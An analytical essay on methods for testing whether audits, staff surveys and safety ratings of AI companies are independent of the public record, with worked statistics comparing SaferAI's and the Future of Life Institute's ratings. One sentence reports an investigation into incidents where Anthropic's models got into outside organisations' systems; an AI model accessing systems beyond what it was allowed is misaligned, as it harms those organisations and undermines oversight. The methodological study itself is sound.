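Suppose a company publishes a policy that lets staff take safety concerns to the board, then hires an auditor, who correctly confirms that the policy exists and that every employee has received a copy. A safety rating and a culture measure both give the company credit for an independent audit, but nobody has asked whether any employee has ever used the policy or what happened afterwards. The company's public account now looks like outside confirmation because an auditor has repeated it.

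The auditor in this example is honest and competent, but the company chose the questions, and a more expensive audit of the same questions would not help. Such an audit will match the public record even if the record is wrong, as will a staff survey answered from press reports.

A company that chooses its own auditor can also distort its results by hiring a lenient one. Suppose five equally good auditors would each score a company with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100. A company that picked one at random would get a fair score on average, but a company that could predict the scores and hire the most generous auditor would gain about 12 points on average. Real companies can't predict scores this well, but they can learn which auditors are lenient, and those that try hardest to find them will gain the most.

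Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes a current example of the concern about independence. Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture for its work as an evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic said in its announcement that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture may meet that standard because it is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the people who run the joint business would presumably prefer a favorable report.

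A similar question arises with OpenAI and Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He takes the refusal as a sign of Goodfire's motives, and it suggests that Goodfire values its independence. The report also shows how close an evaluator can come to becoming part of the company it evaluates.

A company-funded audit can still be useful. An auditor who is free to follow unexpected evidence can report things the company didn't want to hear, and unfavorable findings are particularly convincing when the company chose the auditor. Favorable findings deserve less weight until readers know who wrote the questions, which staff the auditor could interview without the company's knowledge, and whether the company could have stopped publication.

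### How publication uses up independence

Inside evidence becomes part of the public record when someone publishes it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the missed warnings on the day OpenAI disclosed them. Anyone who has since built a culture measure from press coverage could have included them, and the Future of Life Institute will presumably consider them in the next edition of its safety ratings. The culture measure and the safety rating would then share an input that neither had before.

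Publishing an audit can greatly increase the agreement between two safety scores. Suppose the scores are uncorrelated, and the people behind each then revise them to give the audit half the weight. If the audit's results are also uncorrelated with both original scores, and all three vary equally, the correlation between the revised scores will be 0.5, whether or not the audit is right.

Publishing an accurate audit still makes the public record a better guide to culture, and may make every score that uses the audit more valid. But agreement between those scores becomes weaker evidence that they are accurate. A rating that matched the auditor's findings before publication would have been evidence for both, whereas a match after publication may only mean that the raters read the audit.

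The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its Summer 2026 edition on 3 June, before OpenAI revealed anything about the incident. The August reports can't have influenced those grades, so a researcher could fairly use the reports to check them. The same check won't work for the next edition, because its graders will be able to read the reports.

However, an incident at one company isn't enough to check a ranking of nine. Researchers would need similar evidence about the others, and so far they have very little. Tom's Guide reports that METR is also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models got into outside organisations' systems, which would bring the number of companies to two. When a company lets investigators in, missed warnings that would otherwise have stayed private enter the public record. If raters count only what they can read, OpenAI could lose marks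 for allowing an investigation that its competitors have avoided.

An auditor could preserve some independence by giving a sealed score for each company's culture to a third party and releasing it after the next ratings come out. The scores would then be a fair test of those ratings. But an auditor who finds that a company is ignoring a serious danger can't reasonably wait for the next ratings before telling anyone, so the most important findings would probably be the first to enter the public record.

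## How to test whether a new source is independent

A staff survey or an audit can repeat the public record even though it comes from inside a company, so anyone who collects such evidence needs to check whether it does. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach explains what the check has to achieve in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018). He argues that a new way of detecting a result helps if it can rule out a rival explanation that earlier ways did not. We should expect to see the result again if the favoured explanation is true, and expect not to see it if the rival is true.

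His main example is the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown first suspected that the unusual shape of that plant's pollen caused the motion, but pollen from other plants moved too. A vital force in living matter was another possible explanation, but powdered minerals also moved, including a fragment of the Sphinx. Each experiment ruled out one explanation, and physicists eventually accepted that invisible movements in the water were pushing the grains.

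When an AI company's safety rating agrees with a measure of its safety culture, the favoured explanation is that both track the culture, and the rival is that both repeat a misleading public record. A second culture measure built from press coverage would agree with the first in either case, so it can't distinguish between them. A survey of staff about their own experiences could, because it would probably agree only if the public record were accurate.

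Suppose a reader gives the favoured explanation a probability of 50%, the rival 40%, and everything else 10%. A survey then ranks the companies in the same order. If this match was 70% likely under the favoured explanation, 20% likely under the rival and 50% likely otherwise, the probability of the favoured explanation rises to 73%. In the ideal case that Schupbach analyses, the match would be nearly certain under the favoured explanation and nearly impossible under the rival, and the probability would rise to 91%. Another measure built from the press would leave the probability at 50%.

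Schupbach argues that the usual statistical definitions of independence are too strict. Brown's experiments shared a microscope, a liquid and a method of suspending particles, so one fault could have affected many of them, but each still ruled out a particular rival explanation. A survey and an audit can likewise be independent even if they cover the same teams in the same month, as long as neither gets its answers from the press.

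A useful source has to be free of the public record's errors and also have some connection to safety culture. A random number generator shares no evidence with any safety rating, but nobody would expect its numbers to match even a perfect rating.

Schupbach's approach eliminates only the rival explanations that somebody has thought of. Two measures can depend on each other through shared items, borrowed scores or reputation, and no single test detects all of these.

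### Tracing each item to its original event

The most direct test is to list every item of evidence behind each measure and trace it to the event it came from. Suppose a safety rating has 20 items, a culture measure has 12, and 8 are common to both. The shared items make up 40% of the rating and two thirds of the culture measure. The two thirds matters more here because it limits how much the culture measure can add to the rating.

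The overlap also produces some correlation by itself. If all the items were uncorrelated and had equal variance, and each measure were a simple average of its items, the two measures would still have a correlation of 8/√(12 × 20), or 0.52. The shared items alone could therefore account for an observed correlation of 0.5.

Researchers have to trace the events behind each measure as well as the documents it cites. Two measures overlap if one cites the news report on OpenAI's restrictive agreements and the other cites the complaint to regulators about them. Researchers also have to trace missing evidence. For the Winter 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, and its grading sheets record this under one indicator after another. A culture measure that gives these companies 0 for having no published framework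 uses the same evidence as the index, even though there is no document to cite.

A source passes if few of its items come from events that the rating also relied on, and fails if most do. Ideally, the threshold is set in advance and two people trace the items separately. If they can't establish where an item came from, they should count it as shared.

### Scoring again without the shared items

Researchers can then remove the shared items from both measures and recalculate the correlation. In the example, this leaves 12 items in the rating and 4 in the culture measure. If the items are unrelated, the correlation between the measures falls from 0.52 to 0, which is a clear failure. If any two different items have a correlation of 0.3 because they all partly reflect culture, the correlation between the measures falls only from 0.93 to 0.73, which is a pass. This smaller drop occurs because the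 measures have lost their common items and some of their reliability.

Passing the test doesn't prove that culture connects the remaining items, since the size of a company's policy team or the scorers' general impression of the company could also connect them.

The test is easy to run on SaferAI's assessment because *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the weight of each criterion and every company's score on it. It is harder to run on the AI Safety Index, because an outsider can remove a whole domain but not an individual piece of evidence, such as a resignation. The Future of Life Institute could solve this by asking a few extra reviewers to grade a second version of the sheets without the shared items.

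After the test, the shared items should go back in, because a measure without them could be a poor guide to culture.

### Scoring without company names

A company's reputation can still influence scorers after shared items are removed. To test for this, researchers can give half the scorers files with the companies' names and the other half the same files without them. The source passes if the two groups give similar scores, and fails if the scorers who see the names rate admired companies higher, and companies with a bad reputation lower, than the other group does.

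The result means little if the scorers can tell which company they are reading about, and AI companies are easy to recognize. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind uses the term Critical Capability Levels, so an expert could identify either from a few words. Researchers would have to replace such terms, along with the names of models, executives and products. They may be unable to disguise evidence about a famous resignation without deleting most of the informative details.

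Scorers should therefore try to match each file to a company after scoring. With nine files and nine names, someone guessing at random would get one right on average, and four or more right only about 2% of the time. If most scorers get six or seven right, similar scores in the two groups don't count as a pass, because removing the names didn't make the files anonymous.

In a more demanding version, researchers put the wrong company names on some files. If the same answers from staff get a better score under Anthropic's name than under xAI's, the difference must come from the name. Scorers should agree beforehand that some labels may be false, and the researchers should never publish the mislabelled scores as ratings.

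Survey answers are easier to anonymise than documents. A scorer who reads only that 64% of staff got a reply within a month has little to identify the company by. But anonymising only keeps knowledge of the company from influencing the scoring. It can still influence the answers, since staff know where they work.

### Sealing scores before later events

The students in Staw's study described their groups differently after hearing how well the groups had supposedly done, and scorers who know about a scandal may likewise judge a company differently. To prevent this, scorers can deposit their scores with a third party before later events become known, and state which events will be used to check the scores. These might be court findings, regulators' penalties or problems that the companies themselves confirm over the following year.

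A source passes if the companies it scored low turn out to have more of these problems. If serious problems emerge at three of nine companies and the source had ranked exactly those three lowest, that would be fairly strong evidence, because a random ranking would do so only one time in 84. A source fails if its sealed scores don't match the later events. The failure is especially informative if scores that the same people produce after the events do match.

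A survey can still pass this test even if it only repeats a company's reputation. Journalists and regulators may investigate a company more thoroughly because it already has a bad name, and then find more problems, which the survey would seem to have predicted. One solution is to score the public record on the same day as the survey and seal that score. If the survey predicts later events no better than the sealed score does, the test hasn't shown that the survey adds anything.

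Sealing also can't make two measures independent if they used the same evidence before the date of the seal. For example, a rating and a culture measure could both have relied on the same mistaken account of a resignation before they were sealed.

### Watching what happens when old facts come out

Some facts become public long after they happened, as when xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation. Any effect this had on xAI's culture didn't begin the day the public found out, so a culture score that dropped that day would have been reflecting the public record.

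This test requires scores from shortly before and shortly after publication, so a monthly survey suits it better than a yearly index. It also requires other companies' scores for comparison. If the company's score falls by 15 points in a month when the others fall by 3 on average, the news may explain about 12 points of the fall. A source passes if the company's score changes no more than the others do, and fails if it changes sharply.

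Some jumps have an innocent explanation. Publication can change a company, as when OpenAI dropped the contested clauses from its exit agreements after the press reported them. Employees may also learn something true about their employer from the news. Researchers should therefore look at the first few days after publication, before managers have had time to change much, and at which answers changed.

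Questions about personal experience are the most useful for this test, because this week's headlines can't change whether an employee got a reply last year. If only the answers to general questions jump after the headlines, researchers can drop those questions and keep the rest. If the answers about personal experience jump too, the survey has a more serious problem, because people are probably reinterpreting what happened to them.

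### Partial correlation

Holding the public record fixed with a partial correlation requires a score for the record itself, which could come from someone who reads each company's documents and press coverage and rates how good the company looks in them. Call this score P, the safety rating R and the culture measure M. The researcher predicts R from P and keeps the errors of the prediction, does the same for M, and correlates the two sets of errors. There is a formula that gives the same result directly:

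partial correlation = (corr(R, M) − corr(R, P) × corr(M, P)) / √((1 − corr(R, P)²) × (1 − corr(M, P)²))

Suppose R and M each have a correlation of 0.9 with P. If their correlation with each other is 0.81, the numerator is 0.81 − 0.81, so the partial correlation is 0. The record then explains all of the agreement, as in the model where both scores depend only on a shared record. If their correlation is 0.85, the numerator is 0.04 and the denominator is 0.19, so the partial correlation is about 0.21, and little agreement remains after accounting for the record.

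A clearly positive partial correlation can be a false pass, and a value near 0 can be a false failure. Error in the record score can produce a false pass. In the example with an agreement of 0.81, suppose the record is scored imperfectly, so that the score has a correlation of 0.9 with what the record really shows. R and M then each have a correlation of 0.81 with the score, and the partial correlation rises from 0 to 0.45. The two measures appear to share something beyond the record, but the 0.45 comes entirely from the record's influence, which the imperfect score does not fully remove.

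The test can wrongly fail an independent source when the record is accurate. Suppose the record reflected culture perfectly, and R and M each followed culture closely, although nobody who produced them had looked at the record. Holding the record fixed would then also hold culture fixed, so the partial correlation would be 0 even though R and M were independent and good measures.

If M comes entirely from the record, its partial correlation with any independent source will be 0, even if that source is a perfect staff survey, because M contains no other information that could correlate with the survey. Testing a survey this way therefore requires a second source that also does not draw on the record, such as an auditor's interviews. If the survey and the interviews each have a correlation of 0.8 with culture, and the record has a correlation of only 0.3 with it, the partial correlation between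 the survey and the interviews will be 0.62. If staff answer the survey from what they have read in the press, the partial correlation will be 0.

### A worked example with two published ratings

SaferAI's assessment and the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 index allow a rough version of these comparisons. The index's safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators, so if shared inputs were the main reason the two ratings agreed, that domain should agree with SaferAI's scores more closely than the other five domains do.

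The two could have influenced each other in several ways. Both groups of raters read version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, and probably the same versions of the other companies' frameworks. SaferAI updated its online ratings in October 2025, before the institute's reviewers began grading on 10 November. The grading sheets for the safety frameworks domain also included a link to SaferAI's ratings site, so a reviewer could have looked up the scores.

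Five companies appear in both ratings. The table gives their SaferAI scores in percent, the institute's domain scores on a scale from 0 to 4.3, and the correlation between each domain and SaferAI's scores. The SaferAI scores come from a 2026 revision that changed little from the December 2025 version. Anthropic, for example, went from 35% to 34%.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Correlation with SaferAI | Without Google DeepMind |
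|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, overall | 34 | 33 | 20 | 21 | 16 | | |
| Governance and accountability | 2.82 | 2.54 | 1.80 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Risk assessment | 3.18 | 3.00 | 2.68 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.65 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Information sharing | 3.74 | 3.00 | 2.28 | 0.85 | 2.20 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Current harms | 2.43 | 1.77 | 2.10 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
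| Existential safety | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

The calculation for safety frameworks shows how to get these correlations:

1. SaferAI's scores average 24.8, so the five companies differ from the average by 9.2, 8.2, −4.8, −3.8 and −8.8.
2. The institute's scores for safety frameworks average 2.154, so the differences are 0.496, 0.396, 0.296, −0.534 and −0.654.
3. Multiplying each company's two differences and adding the results gives 14.17.
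4. The squared differences add up to 266.8 for SaferAI and 1.203 for the institute. The square root of 266.8 × 1.203 is 17.92.
5. The correlation is 14.17/17.92, or 0.79.

The domain built on SaferAI's indicators ranks only third in agreement with SaferAI. The governance and accountability domain agrees much more closely, although it covers company structure and whistleblowing instead of safety frameworks. On its face, this is evidence against the idea that shared indicators produced the agreement.

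But the result depends on Google DeepMind. Without it, the correlation for safety frameworks rises from 0.79 to 0.99 and becomes the highest of the six. Stelling and colleagues marked Google DeepMind's framework down for discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute reports that its reviewers commended the same framework for adding harmful manipulation and misalignment to the risks it covers. They scored it nearly as high as OpenAI's.

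This disagreement is informative despite the small numbers. The two groups had the same indicators and presumably the same document but reached different conclusions, so the institute's reviewers didn't simply copy SaferAI's scores for Google DeepMind. The results for the other four companies could reflect either copying or an honest reading of the same documents.

The six domains are also not independent tests. The same panel graded all of them, and their scores are closely related. For these five companies, the safety frameworks and governance scores have a correlation of 0.92. A domain's scores can therefore agree with SaferAI's because they resemble the safety frameworks scores, even if the domain contains none of SaferAI's evidence. This example illustrates the method and shouldn't be taken as evidence of how much the two ratings depend on each other.

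### What nine companies can show

Even nine companies, as in the Summer 2026 index, are too few for most of these tests. Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty of a correlation r by converting it to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n companies. For a correlation of 0.8, z is 1.10. With nine companies, the standard error is 0.41, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.30 to 1.90, which corresponds to correlations from about 0.29 to 0.96.

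A researcher who finds a correlation of 0.8 can't tell whether the true agreement is weak or nearly perfect. With five companies, the confidence interval would run from −0.28 to 0.99, so the researcher couldn't rule out that the measures were unrelated. Partial correlations are less precise still, because accounting for the record uses up some of the data. With nine companies, the interval around the earlier example's 0.21 would run from −0.58 to 0.80.

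If removing the shared items lowers the correlation between the two measures from 0.8 to 0.5, the fall doesn't establish that the new source has failed the test, because with nine companies it could easily be due to chance. Having few companies is less of a problem for tests that examine items or events. A researcher can trace 12 items however few companies there are, and 50 scorers reading files with and without company names can show whether the names affect these nine companies' scores.

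### Measuring the same companies again

The Future of Life Institute publishes a new edition of its index about twice a year, but the scores change too little for each edition to add much data. According to the Institute, Anthropic scored 2.64 in Summer 2025 and 2.67 in Winter 2025. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports a score of 2.66 for Summer 2026.

The overall scores of the seven companies in both 2025 editions have a correlation of 0.95 between editions. By the formula for dependent reviewers, the 14 scores are equivalent to about 14/1.95, or 7.2, independent scores. A second edition therefore adds almost nothing to a simple comparison between companies.

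Repeated measurement is more useful for studying changes, because a company's size, home country and long-standing reputation change little between editions and so can't easily explain why its score rises or falls. If a confidential survey and a safety rating both show a company improving over the same six months, their agreement is better evidence than if both merely rank it highly.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved Meta up from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth, and xAI down from fourth to seventh. Staff surveys at both companies in November 2025 and May 2026 could have shown whether employees had noticed the same changes before the institute published its results. Two companies are too few to settle much, but surveys that found the opposite would have been a reason to look more closely.

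However, changes in rank can exaggerate changes in score. In Winter 2025, the companies in fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 points of each other, so Meta needed only a small gain to pass two of them. The institute also changes its reviewers and indicators between editions. OpenAI's score rose by 0.21 and Google DeepMind's by 0.32 from Summer to Winter 2025, and some of that may have come from the two new reviewers rather than from changes at the companies.

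### Comparing teams within companies

A company has only one overall score but may have dozens of teams. If researchers surveyed 40 teams and found a correlation of 0.8 between the teams' answers and some other measure, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.65 to 0.89, provided the teams were independent of one another. Teams with the same senior managers aren't fully independent, so the true interval would be wider.

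Comparing teams within one company also reduces much of the reputation problem. Teams at OpenAI all share the company's public reputation, so it can't explain why one team says managers respond to concerns and another says they don't. Researchers could check the difference against internal records, such as how long each team's concerns took to resolve. If the teams that waited longer also gave worse answers, the survey would have passed a test that the press couldn't have influenced much.

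Companies would have to give researchers access to those records. The result would also apply only to the survey, because nobody publishes safety ratings of individual teams. A survey that passed could then be used to test the ratings, but that test would again involve only nine companies. Researchers would also have to check that staff at different companies use the answer scale in the same way, because people at a company that encourages criticism may be harsher about their managers than people at a company that punishes it.
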